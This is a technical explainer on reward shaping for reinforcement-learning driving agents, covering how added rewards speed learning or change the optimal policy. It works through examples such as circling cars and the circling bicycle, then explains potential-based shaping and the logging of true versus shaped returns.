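# Reward shaping with human-defined rewards in reinforcement learning for self-driving agents

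## What a driving agent is rewarded for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favor actions that lead to more reward. Reward shaping adds extra reward during training to the reward that defines the task, so that the agent learns faster. Researchers who train self-driving agents often use reward shaping, and they design the extra reward themselves. It often helps, but it can also change which way of driving earns the most reward, and a designer who looks only at how fast the agent learns may not notice.

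### One simulated drive

Learning to drive by trial and error involves many crashes, so researchers rely heavily on simulators. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator. CARLA's server program computes the physics and renders the town, traffic and weather, while a client program runs the agent. Simulated time moves in steps, typically of a tenth of a second.

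At every step the agent receives the state, a description of its situation. To follow the car ahead, it may need only its own speed, the difference in speed and the gap between the cars. A trip across town requires camera images or laser scans as well as the planned route. Strictly, a camera image is only an observation of the state, because it can miss things that are part of the state, such as a pedestrian behind a van. The agent then picks an action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that set the steering angle and acceleration directly, and others that choose a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and leave a separate controller to carry it out. The simulator computes the consequences and returns the next state and a reward. This repeats until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. The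 agent chooses its action in each state using a rule called the policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts this policy.

A reward function is the formula that assigns a number to each step of a drive. Isele and colleagues wrote a short one in 2018 for crossing intersections, which *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists in full. Each step lasts a fifth of a second. The agent loses 0.01 per step, loses 10 if it collides, and gains 1 when it gets across. A crossing that takes ten seconds, or 50 steps, has a return (total reward) of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An agent that hesitates for twenty seconds and never crosses gets −1, and one that crashes after five seconds gets −10.25, so the returns rank the three drives in the same order most passengers would.

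In practice the agent usually maximises a discounted return. Researchers multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, at most 1, once for every step it lies in the future:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The intersection work, like most of the other papers that Knox and colleagues describe in detail, sets γ = 0.99. Viewed from the first step, the +1 on the fiftieth step then counts for about 0.61, and the successful crossing as a whole for about 0.22. People don't value arriving one per cent less for every fifth of a second it takes. Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to training deep networks, and think that rewards in a task that has an end should simply be added up.

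The agent often also keeps a value function, which estimates the return it will collect from a given state, or from a given action in that state. In the simplest version, after each step the agent moves its estimate for the state it just left towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the state it reached. A successful crossing therefore raises the estimate first for the last state before the far side of the junction, and only on later attempts for the states before that one.

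### Why feedback on a drive comes late

A two-minute drive at ten steps a second has 1,200 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for arriving is worth about six millionths at the start. Raising γ makes the reward count for more, but the agent still has to work out which of the 1,200 steering and pedal commands helped the car arrive. Knox and colleagues list this among the main challenges of writing a driving reward, because much of a drive's value depends on whether the car reaches its destination, and drives last minutes or hours.

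An untrained agent is worse off still, because it rarely reaches its destination. It receives penalties early and may never receive the reward for arriving. *DriveMind* (2025) includes a baseline agent whose only reward is a penalty for collisions, and notes that the best strategy under such a reward is often to stay put. Agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps) also settled at speeds near zero when they had no positive reward for driving. These baselines had no reward for arriving, but an agent that has never arrived learns from much the same feedback.

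A reward is sparse when it is zero on almost every step, and dense when it gives some information on nearly every step. Delavari and colleagues list sparse reward as a persistent problem in the field. More than 80% of the studies they surveyed use methods that learn directly from experience, without a model of how the world responds. These methods often need a lot of experience even when the reward is informative.

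Designers add rewards that guide the agent towards its goal. According to *CaRL* (2025), early driving agents learned from simple rewards, such as one for forward speed with the drive ending at the first infraction, and succeeded only where there was no other traffic. Later rewards had many more terms. The parking agent in *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) has a clear goal, to park precisely and stably, but its designers judged a reward for the finished manoeuvre too sparse to learn from efficiently. They added penalties for time and for switching between forward and reverse, and terms for lane, alignment and distance that apply throughout the manoeuvre.

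### True reward, shaping reward and shaped reward

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formulation. R is the true reward, the one that defines the task; the literature also calls it the task reward or environmental reward. F is the shaping reward. During training the agent receives their sum, the shaped reward:

R′ = R + F

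After training, the designers judge the agent on R alone. A policy that scores well on R′ but badly on R has failed, however quickly the agent learned it. Whether the same policy scores best on both depends on the form of F.

Reward shaping adds hints to an existing environmental reward, R. In a video game, R can be the score, and in chess it can be a win or a loss, but driving has no built-in equivalent. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, name the lack of an underlying reward function as a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning in real cars. They add that even if such a function exists, it may take several forms, because human drivers change their objectives with the circumstances. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) likewise describes the real driving reward as sparse and usually impossible to observe directly, and uses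 the share of tasks completed as its measure. Driving researchers therefore write the "environmental" reward as well as the hints.

Specifying the reward function R is hard even without shaping rewards. According to Knox and colleagues, R might have to cover progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car, all weighed on behalf of stakeholders who differ from place to place. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no standard definition of safety, progress or comfort that a designer could put into a reward.

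An obvious measure of progress is the share of the route completed. Knox and colleagues test it on two imaginary cars, one that always stops exactly halfway and one that completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both average 50% progress, but the first strands its passengers, and Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the second for their own commutes. A better measure would need to reflect what a passenger can do at the drop-off point, but a car seldom has that information.

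### Outcomes and hints

The standard textbooks have a rule for writing R, which Knox and colleagues condense to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Subtracting 10 for a collision follows this rule because people want to avoid collisions in themselves, though the number 10 is open to argument. A penalty for straying from the lane centre breaks the rule, since passengers gain nothing from being twenty centimetres closer to the centre. Designers reward keeping to the centre because it usually goes along with good driving, but a good driver moves over to pass a cyclist.

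Knox and colleagues also explain why the difference matters during training. Any two terms in a reward can conflict. For instance, a penalty for fuel use discourages accelerating to avoid a crash. If both terms measure outcomes and are weighted correctly, an agent that increases its total reward by trading one for the other improves the drive overall. If one of the terms is a hint, the agent can earn more of it while making the drive worse.

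Many reward functions mix the two. The agent in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) learns from a sum of four terms, each weighted by a β. The paper presents the terms together as a balance of progress, safety and rule compliance. The last column of this report's table applies the textbook rule to each term.

| Term | Formula | Outcome or hint |
|---|---|---|
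| Progress | β_d × metres gained along the lane since the last step, if driving the right way | Arguable, as with the two cars above |
| Speed | β_s × speed ÷ 80 km/h | Hint: stands in for a timely arrival |
| Lane position | −β_c × distance from lane centre ÷ lane width | Hint |
| End of drive | A bonus for completing the route, a penalty for a crash or for leaving the road | Outcome |

Some reward terms are hard to classify as either shaping or part of R. In a 2018 study of highway driving, Aradi and colleagues rewarded their agent for being in the lane further to the right when no car was in the way. This term appears to be a hint about lane choice, but in some US states, where drivers must keep right unless they are passing, it measures obedience to the law and arguably belongs in R. Knox and colleagues conclude that the classification depends on where the car is.

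Even the lane-centre penalty could be defended as part of the task rather than shaping. Another group built a low-level module that receives a command naming the lane to drive in, so one could argue that its whole task is to stay in that lane. Knox and colleagues still lean towards calling the penalty shaping, because the command does not require perfect centring. They accept that such classifications are partly subjective, and their audit of published driving rewards depends on the same kind of judgement.

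### Adding a reward and replacing one

Bahrpeyma uses the word "shaping" only when the designer keeps R and adds another term to it. A designer may instead replace R, for example with a learned model of what people prefer. The known guarantees that an extra term leaves the best policy unchanged apply directly only when R is kept. Showing that a replacement also preserves the best policy requires a separate proof relating it to R.

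A designer can also help an agent without doing either. One way is to spread the return of a finished drive over its steps, and another is to relabel the drive, scoring it as though the place the car reached had been its goal. The designer can also leave the reward alone and change another part of the training. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) compares several of these options in CARLA. One agent learns from a dense reward and another from the sparse task reward only. A third combines the sparse reward with relabelling, and a fourth combines it with knowledge distilled from dense-reward training. For every agent, a drive counts as a success if the car reaches the goal, or completes an overtaking manoeuvre, without a collision.

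This scheme is hard to apply when a paper gives its reward as a single sum without separating R from F. The four-term reward above can be read as shaping, with the end-of-drive term as R and the other three as F. The whole sum could equally be a substitute for a true reward that nobody wrote down. Both readings are possible unless the designers say which part they would keep after training.

Human-defined reward comes from three sources. Engineers write formulas, like those in the table. A person can watch the agent drive and signal approval or disapproval, or say which of two drives was better. Designers have also recently begun to describe the driving they want to a language model and let it write the reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did this for a racing game, using a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as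 text) and human feedback to judge the results. Their agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent.

Whether a human-defined reward counts as shaping depends on whether it is added to R or replaces it, not on where it comes from. A watching person's approval is shaping when it is added to R, but a reward model fitted to that person's judgements and used in place of R is a replacement. By Bahrpeyma's definitions, a reward function generated by a language model is also a replacement, unless the designers keep a task reward and add the function's output to it.

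## How an added reward changes what the agent learns

### One update with the extra term

Suppose an agent has never reached its destination. The true reward R is 1 on arrival and 0 before that, and the agent's value estimates V are still zero everywhere. The car has drifted towards the kerb. On this step it happens to steer back to the lane centre and receives a shaping reward F of 0.02.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn from the temporal-difference error, the gap between what a step turned out to be worth and what the agent had expected:

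δ = R + F + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the car left and s′ is the state it reached. Without F, every term is zero and the agent learns nothing. With F, δ is 0.02. If the agent corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error, V(s) rises from 0 to 0.002. On later drives, this increase spreads to the states before s, as it would after an arrival.

The error reaches the policy through the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. Doroudian and Taghavifar (2024), in *CLIP-RLDrive*, write out the calculation for a car at an intersection that trains on the simulator's reward plus a score from a vision-language model. Their PPO agent adds up the errors from the current step onwards:

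A = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later errors count. Training then adjusts the network along the policy gradient, the average of A × ∇ log π(a|s), where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more probable in state s. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, so the car in the example will steer back to the centre more often. PPO also clips the update, which limits its size by ignoring any further gain from an action once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion. An advantage has the same effect on the update whether it comes from F or R.

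A policy's value under the shaped reward R′ = R + F is its value under R plus its value under F. So F can change the ranking of two actions only if they lead to different amounts of F, now or later. A bonus that is the same at every step gives the agent no information about steering, but it adds more to the return of long drives than short ones.

### How much faster learning becomes

Even after the agent first reaches the goal, the value of reaching it takes time to spread back to the start of the route. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, count the sweeps this takes for an algorithm that updates every state once per sweep. A goal d steps away first affects the starting state on sweep d. If the designer also rewards subgoals, the agent can find its way after only as many sweeps as there are steps in the longest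 gap between consecutive subgoals. In their example maze, the number of sweeps falls from 8 to 3. The result assumes an environment without randomness, and subgoals that the agent must pass in a fixed order and can collect only once.

They also trained agents on a small Pacman game. After 1,000 games, an agent with rewards only for winning and losing won 0.6% of the time, while one that also got a point per food pellet won 78.0%. After 2,500 games, they won 96.0% and 98.4% of the time, so the pellet reward mostly sped up learning. An ablation in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) shows the same pattern. On a task with three sub-tasks in sequence, the agent with shaping converged in 75 episodes. The agent without shaping satisfied the specification only 5.67% of the time after 75 episodes, though it eventually reached a similar level.

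How much an added reward helps an agent depends on how hard the original reward is to find by chance. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) analyses a simple algorithm that tries each action, behaves randomly afterwards and compares the average returns. For a task of T steps with A possible actions per step, the algorithm needs about T² × A^H steps of experience, where H is the "effective horizon". H is about as large as T if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, so the experience needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, but H barely depends on T if every correct action earns a reward.

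H stays just as low when those same rewards all arrive together at the end, so delay alone does not make a task hard for this algorithm. A task is hard when random behaviour after a good action almost never leads to a better return than random behaviour after a bad one. An untrained car that must cross a town before it receives any reward faces this problem. H is only a rough predictor of training time. Across 77 shaped versions of small gridworld tasks, the predicted change in training time correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action. An older measure did better for DQN, at 0.70.

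Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, attribute part of the benefit to the agent having fewer places to visit. When their agent starts in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on the left, good hints let it rule out the right side early and learn much faster. In a single corridor, the agent has nothing to rule out, so the gain is small. Where only a few paths lead to the goal, poor hints along those paths slow learning considerably. The proof covers an algorithm that uses the hints to cap its value estimates and direct its exploration, so it does not directly apply to an agent that simply trains on R + F.

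Agents can also learn slowly from a dense reward. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares two reward functions that give every state its own reward. One leaves almost no difference in value between the best action and the next best, and agents learn much more slowly from it. In the better one, all the intermediate rewards are negative, so that the agent does not learn to prefer them to the goal.

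### A car that circles the block

That last precaution matters for driving, where designers often reward good behaviour at every step. Suppose the car receives a reward of G = 1 for arriving, which ends the drive, and a reward of c for each step in the lane centre, including the step on which it arrives. The discount factor γ is 0.99 and there is no time limit. The car can stay centred all the way to its destination, or turn off just before the end and circle the block forever, still centred.

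If the route takes n steps, arriving has a shaped return of

c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿ⁻¹G = c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ⁻¹G

Circling forever has a shaped return of c/(1 − γ). Subtracting the lane payments that both drives collect, circling wins when

cγⁿ/(1 − γ) > γⁿ⁻¹G

Dividing both sides by γⁿ⁻¹ removes n:

c > G(1 − γ)/γ = 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101

The length of the route doesn't affect which drive earns more, because both earn the same lane rewards until the moment of arrival. At that point the car can take G once, or skip it and collect c on every later step. With γ = 0.99, an endless series of lane rewards is worth about a hundred times a single one, so even a lane reward of about a hundredth of the arrival reward can add up to as much as arriving. The car would collect just as much by parking in the lane centre, if it could, as by circling.

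The returns for a route of 200 steps, or 20 seconds at ten steps a second, are as follows.

| Lane reward c | Shaped return, arriving | Shaped return, circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.008 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 1.87 | 2.00 |

The true return is the same in every row: 0.14 for arriving and 0 for circling.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a similar inequality for agents that learn by imitating an expert. Their idealised agent receives a fixed positive reward whenever it does what the expert would do, and no separate reward for finishing. If γ is at least 0.618, the agent does better by alternating between right and wrong actions just short of the goal than by finishing. They call this survival bias. The route length cancels out of this inequality too. In the best-known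 case, which Randløv and Alstrøm described in 1998, an agent was learning to ride a bicycle. Bahrpeyma recounts that it received shaping rewards for progress and rode in circles to collect them.

In the Pacman experiment, Zhai and colleagues gave the agent a point for every pellet it ate, then added a point for every step it survived. The supply of pellets was limited, but the agent could earn the survival point again on every step. With the added reward, the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, and after 2,500 games it won 12.9% of the time, compared with 98.4% without the survival reward.

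Potential-based shaping, the subject of the next section, removes the gain from circling by rewarding changes in a score rather than good states. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward in agents that work through long visual tasks. An agent rewarded for its current level of progress receives credit for a completed subgoal again on every later step, while an agent rewarded for the change in progress receives that credit once and loses it if the subgoal is undone. Agents trained on the change completed 3.2 percentage points more tasks.

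### What moves the threshold

A time limit makes circling less attractive because the lane payments eventually stop. If the limit falls m steps after the car could have arrived, circling wins when

c > G(1 − γ) / (γ(1 − γᵐ))

Now the route length matters, because a longer route leaves fewer spare steps before the limit. A limit that leaves 1,000 spare steps changes the threshold very little, to 0.0101. The formula applies only if the agent treats the limit as the end of the drive. Some training code instead adds the estimated value of the last state when time runs out, as though the drive continued, which restores the original threshold.

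| Setting (G = 1) | Circling wins if c exceeds |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, no time limit | 0.0101 |
| γ = 0.99, 100 spare steps | 0.0159 |
| γ = 0.99, 10 spare steps | 0.106 |
| γ = 0.9, no time limit | 0.111 |
| γ = 0.999, no time limit | 0.0010 |
| γ = 1, no time limit | 0 |
| Steps half as long, γ = 0.995 | 0.0050 |

Raising the discount factor γ helps the agent value a distant arrival, but it also increases the value of an endless series of small rewards. Without discounting or a time limit, any positive lane reward makes endless circling worth more than arriving.

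The effect of a shorter time step depends on whether the designer also changes the discount factor, γ. Suppose the simulator goes from ten steps a second to twenty. If γ stays at 0.99, the threshold per step stays at 0.0101, so it takes twice as much lane reward per second to make circling worthwhile. To keep the same discounting per second, the designer has to raise γ to √0.99, or about 0.995, which halves the threshold per step. A lane reward of 0.008, which used to be safe, is then unsafe even though the reward function hasn't changed. Readers therefore need more than the reward function to judge a design, and Knox and colleagues ask researchers to also report the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

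Penalties on every step can cause the opposite problem, which Jena and colleagues call termination bias: the agent ends the episode as soon as it can. With a penalty of p per step, a penalty of C for a crash and a discount factor of γ, crashing at once gives a higher return than waiting forever when p exceeds C(1 − γ)/γ. Isele and colleagues' intersection reward subtracts 10 for a collision and uses γ = 0.99, so the threshold is about 0.101, well above their penalty of 0.01 per step. At 0.2 per step, an agent that had not yet learned to cross would get a higher return by crashing than by waiting forever.

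### Faster learning, a different best policy, or a dead end

An added reward can have three quite different effects, and the lane reward can produce all of them.

At c = 0.001, arriving earns more than twice as much as circling, so it is still the better choice. The lane reward teaches the car to stay on the road, which makes a first arrival more likely. The car therefore learns the same best policy faster, as in the Pacman game with pellets.

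At c = 0.02, the best policy has changed. More training or better exploration won't help, because an agent that explores thoroughly will find that circling yields more reward. Faster learning can hide such a change, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a hidden change may be worse than an openly catastrophic policy. The change can also be less drastic than never arriving. Zhai and colleagues found that when several routes lead to the goal, rewarding subgoals could get an agent there with much less computation, but not necessarily by the shortest path.

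At c = 0.008, arriving still gives a higher return than circling, 0.83 compared with 0.80. But an agent that learns to circle before it has ever arrived has never experienced the larger return, and small changes to its driving may only reduce its lane reward. Training can then stall at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would do better.

Rewards for getting closer to the destination often create dead ends. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) shows that a reward based on distance to the goal can trap a policy elsewhere even when the reward is highest at the goal. *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient* (2020) tests this on a map where a spot near the goal is at most 10 moves from the start, while the route to the goal takes more than 80 and first leads away from it. An agent with a distance reward got stuck at the nearby spot.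 An agent with only the sparse reward kept exploring but did not solve the map either, so removing the distance reward was not enough. A car faces the same problem when its destination is across a river and the bridge is behind it.

Li and colleagues describe a car in ordinary traffic that is rewarded for staying in the lane centre and for driving safely. It quickly learns to stay on track, but may then follow slow vehicles indefinitely. They call this a local optimum, but the behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is one. If overtaking would have earned a higher shaped return, training has stalled and better exploration could help. If following earns more, the agent has learned what the reward favours, and the designer has to change the reward. A designer can check by scoring a competent drive, such as a human driver's, with the shaped reward and comparing the result with the agent's score.

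*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares two rewards for training a simulated robot arm to reach a target. One group of agents received a guiding reward based on distance, with a bonus inside the target, and the other lost 1 per step until it arrived. The guided agents learned faster, but once trained, the others reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version, the others also scored higher on the guiding reward, so the guided agents had not found the best policy even for their own reward. A change in which policy is best therefore cannot fully explain why the guided agents were slower to reach the target.

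The arm experiment replaced one reward with another instead of adding a term. The sparse reward worked because an untrained arm hits the target fairly often by accident. Vasan and colleagues considered about 10 accidental hits in 20,000 steps to be enough. An untrained car that has to cross a town would rarely reach its destination that often.

The closest evidence from driving comes from *Driving Beyond Privilege*, which compared agents trained on a dense reward in CARLA with students that learned to drive from the sparse task reward. The students inherited only the dense-reward agent's learned model of how traffic and the car behave. On unseen routes, they succeeded about 23% more often at lane following, in relative terms, and up to 27 times as often at overtaking. A 27-fold gain implies that the dense-reward agent overtook successfully less than 4% of the time. Because the gap appeared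 on unfamiliar routes, it may reflect poor generalisation as well as the dense reward ranking policies badly.

### Why both returns belong in the log

Training software usually plots the shaped return, because that is what the agent is trained on. Suppose that c = 0.02 and the agent first learns to arrive, then learns to circle instead. Its discounted shaped return rises from 1.87 to 2.00 while its true return falls from 0.14 to 0. If the log adds up rewards without discounting and cuts each drive off after two minutes, the shaped return rises from 5 to 24 while the true return falls from 1 to 0. Someone who sees only the shaped curve will think that training is going well.

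Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting both returns. This means keeping two running totals for each drive, one for R and one for F, before the algorithm adds or rescales anything. Early in training, the shaped return often rises while the true return stays at zero. This isn't necessarily a problem, since the agent may be learning to stay on the road before it can complete a route. If the true return never rises, or starts to fall while the shaped return keeps rising, the designer should look at what the car is doing.

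Even the true return can be misleading when it is measured during training, because the agent is still taking random actions to explore. In *Optimal Reward Shaping*, the parking agent's average score levelled off at around 50 during training, but the same agent scored 95.6 with the random actions switched off. Designers therefore need separate evaluation drives, without exploration and scored on R alone, to measure how well the policy performs.

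## Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). Balancing alone was hard to learn. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that controlled the handlebars and its own lean, received a penalty only when it fell, and fell about 500 times before it could balance. Such an agent would almost never reach a distant goal by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it.

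The agent then rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that the agent was rewarded for heading towards the goal but not penalised for heading away. Circles of a certain size are also physically stable on a bicycle, which made them easy to keep up.

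Later retellings differ. Some place the circles around the goal, and Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, attributes the circles to a reward for balancing. A balancing reward would resemble the lane reward in the previous section, which the car receives for being in a good state. The original reward was for moving in a good direction, and it failed because it counted movement in only one direction.

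On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap takes the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away. If the agent gets a fixed reward for each metre gained and no penalty for metres lost, it gets more reward from 17 laps than from riding straight to the goal. The obvious fix is to subtract the same amount for each metre lost, so that the rewards over a full lap add up to zero.

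### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the agent uses for its return. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward to any true reward R leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The potential can be any function of the state, including a bad one.

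Klassen illustrates the difference with a row of four states that leads to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent gains 1 by stepping forward and back, and it can do so forever. If the four states instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gives 2 but a step back gives −4. The round trip then gives −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

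The proof adds up the shaping rewards of a whole drive. For a drive that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), and to every other potential except those of the first and last states. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

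γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the drive never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials stay within a fixed range, the first term shrinks to zero because γⁿ does. If the drive ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which also makes the first term zero. In both cases, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The car is in s₀ before it makes any decision, so every policy gets the same amount and shaping cannot change how the policies rank.

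This holds on every drive, so it also holds on average when traffic is random. It also holds for poor policies as well as the best one. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward therefore falls short of the optimum under R by the same small margin. This matters because driving agents rarely reach the exact optimum.

### When other rewards are safe too

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), it may change the best policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Parr explains that any reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

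Despite the converse, a shaping reward that is not potential-based can still be harmless in some tasks. For example, the lane reward of 0.001 in the previous section is not potential-based, but arriving remained better than circling. To establish this, a designer has to know the arrival reward, the discount factor and what else the car could do, none of which is needed when the shaping reward comes from a potential.

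A designer can sometimes tell from R that a change is safe. Suppose no best policy runs a red light. An extra penalty for running one then lowers the return only of policies that were already worse, so the best policies stay the same, whatever form the penalty takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result and describes all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe, as Ng and colleagues note, because it scales all returns by the same factor.

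### Applying it to the car that circles the block

Suppose again that the car receives R = 1 for arriving, which ends the drive, and that γ is 0.99. In place of the lane reward, the designer uses the potential

Φ(s) = −(distance to the destination) ÷ 100

with distance measured in steps of driving. A car that starts 100 steps away has a potential of −1. If it moves one step closer, it receives 0.99 × (−0.99) + 1 = 0.0199. If it stays where it is, it receives 0.01, and if it moves one step away, 0.0001. The agent therefore learns something about direction from its very first step.

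Over the whole drive these differences disappear.

| Drive | Shaping return after 100 steps | Shaping return in total | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the destination | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Drives 90 steps, then circles a 10-step block forever | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays parked forever | 0.63 | 1 | 0 |
| Crashes on the 50th step | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The parked car and the car that arrives receive the same discounted total of shaping reward. The parked car gets 0.01 on every step forever, which at a discount factor of 0.99 adds up to 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1. The car that drives to its destination receives the same total sooner. Its shaped return is 1.37 and that of the other three is 1, so the whole difference comes from R.

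Circling would not become the better choice even if the designer multiplied this potential by a thousand, whereas multiplying the lane reward of 0.001 by eleven was enough to make it better.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the theorem needs an extra condition. Klassen requires that every policy be certain to end the drive eventually. A car that can park forever breaks this condition. It would collect nothing for standing still, while a car that arrives would collect 1.

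### Why the potential must be zero when the drive ends

The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) drops out of the return for a finished drive only if the final state has a potential of zero, whether the drive ends in an arrival, a crash or some other event. Code that computes Φ from the car's position can easily get this wrong, because a crashed car still has a position. The agent then receives an extra γΦ(sₙ) on the last step, which rewards or penalizes ending the drive there, depending on its sign.

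Suppose a designer uses the share of the route completed as the potential. A broken-down lorry blocks the road when the car has covered 90% of the route, so Φ = 0.9. The car can wait behind the lorry forever, for a true return of 0, or drive into it, which ends the drive with a true return of −0.5.

| Potential after the crash | Shaped return, waiting | Shaped return, crashing | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
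| 0 | −0.9 | −1.4 | Waiting |
| 0.9, left as it was | −0.9 | −0.51 | Crashing |

In the first row, waiting is better than crashing by 0.5, the same margin as under R. In the second, crashing is better, because the agent keeps its credit for the route if it crashes but slowly loses it while waiting.

Negative potentials have the opposite effect. With the distance potential, a car whose sensor fails 60 steps from the destination has Φ = −0.6. Suppose R gives 0.3 for pulling over and ending the drive. If the code leaves the potential at −0.6 when the drive ends, the shaped return is about 0.31 for pulling over and 0.6 for never ending the drive, so the agent learns not to pull over.

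The survival bias in the previous section has the same cause. A flat bonus of k per step equals γΦ − Φ when the potential Φ is −k/(1 − γ) in every state. The bonus would be harmless if drives never ended, but a drive that ends loses the remaining bonuses, and no reward on the last step makes up for them.

If the training code ends the drive at a time limit, the potential must be zero there too. If the code instead adds the estimated value of the last state, the designer should keep the potential at its usual value, because the estimate already accounts for the potential.

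Setting the potential to zero when a car crashes can look like a mistake in the log. If the car crashes 50 steps from its destination, its distance potential rises from −0.5 to 0, so it receives 0.5 at once. One more step towards the destination would have earned it about 0.015. Crashing doesn't earn more shaping reward in total, since a car that drove on would have collected the same 0.5 later. But if the agent's value estimates all start at zero, they don't yet include that later reward, and its first updates make crashing more likely. R has to contain the crash penalty, and the agent may need many crashes to learn that driving on gives a higher return.

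### A potential as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why the early updates go wrong. He compares two agents that keep a table of Q-values, estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but Wiewiora adds Φ(s) to all its Q-values for state s before training starts. The first agent corrects its estimate by a share of

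R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where max picks the best next action a′. The second agent's error is

R + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same expression with the terms in a different order. Given the same experience, both agents make the same corrections throughout training, and their Q-values for a state always differ by Φ(s).

They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, since adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the comparison. Wiewiora notes that almost every selection rule in use works this way, including taking the action with the highest Q-value, with or without occasional random actions. For the crashing car, the distance potential is equivalent to starting with an estimate of −0.5 for driving on at 50 steps from the destination, while a drive that has ended is worth 0, so a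 crash looks attractive at first.

The equivalence also suggests what a good potential is. Klassen and Parr both observe that the ideal Φ is the value function of the best policy, because the agent then starts with the right answer. In the example, that value is γ^(d−1) at distance d, since d−1 steps remain after the next one. With this potential, every step towards the destination earns a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every mistake earns less than 0. A designer who knew the best value function would not need to train the agent, so in practice the aim is to approximate it roughly.

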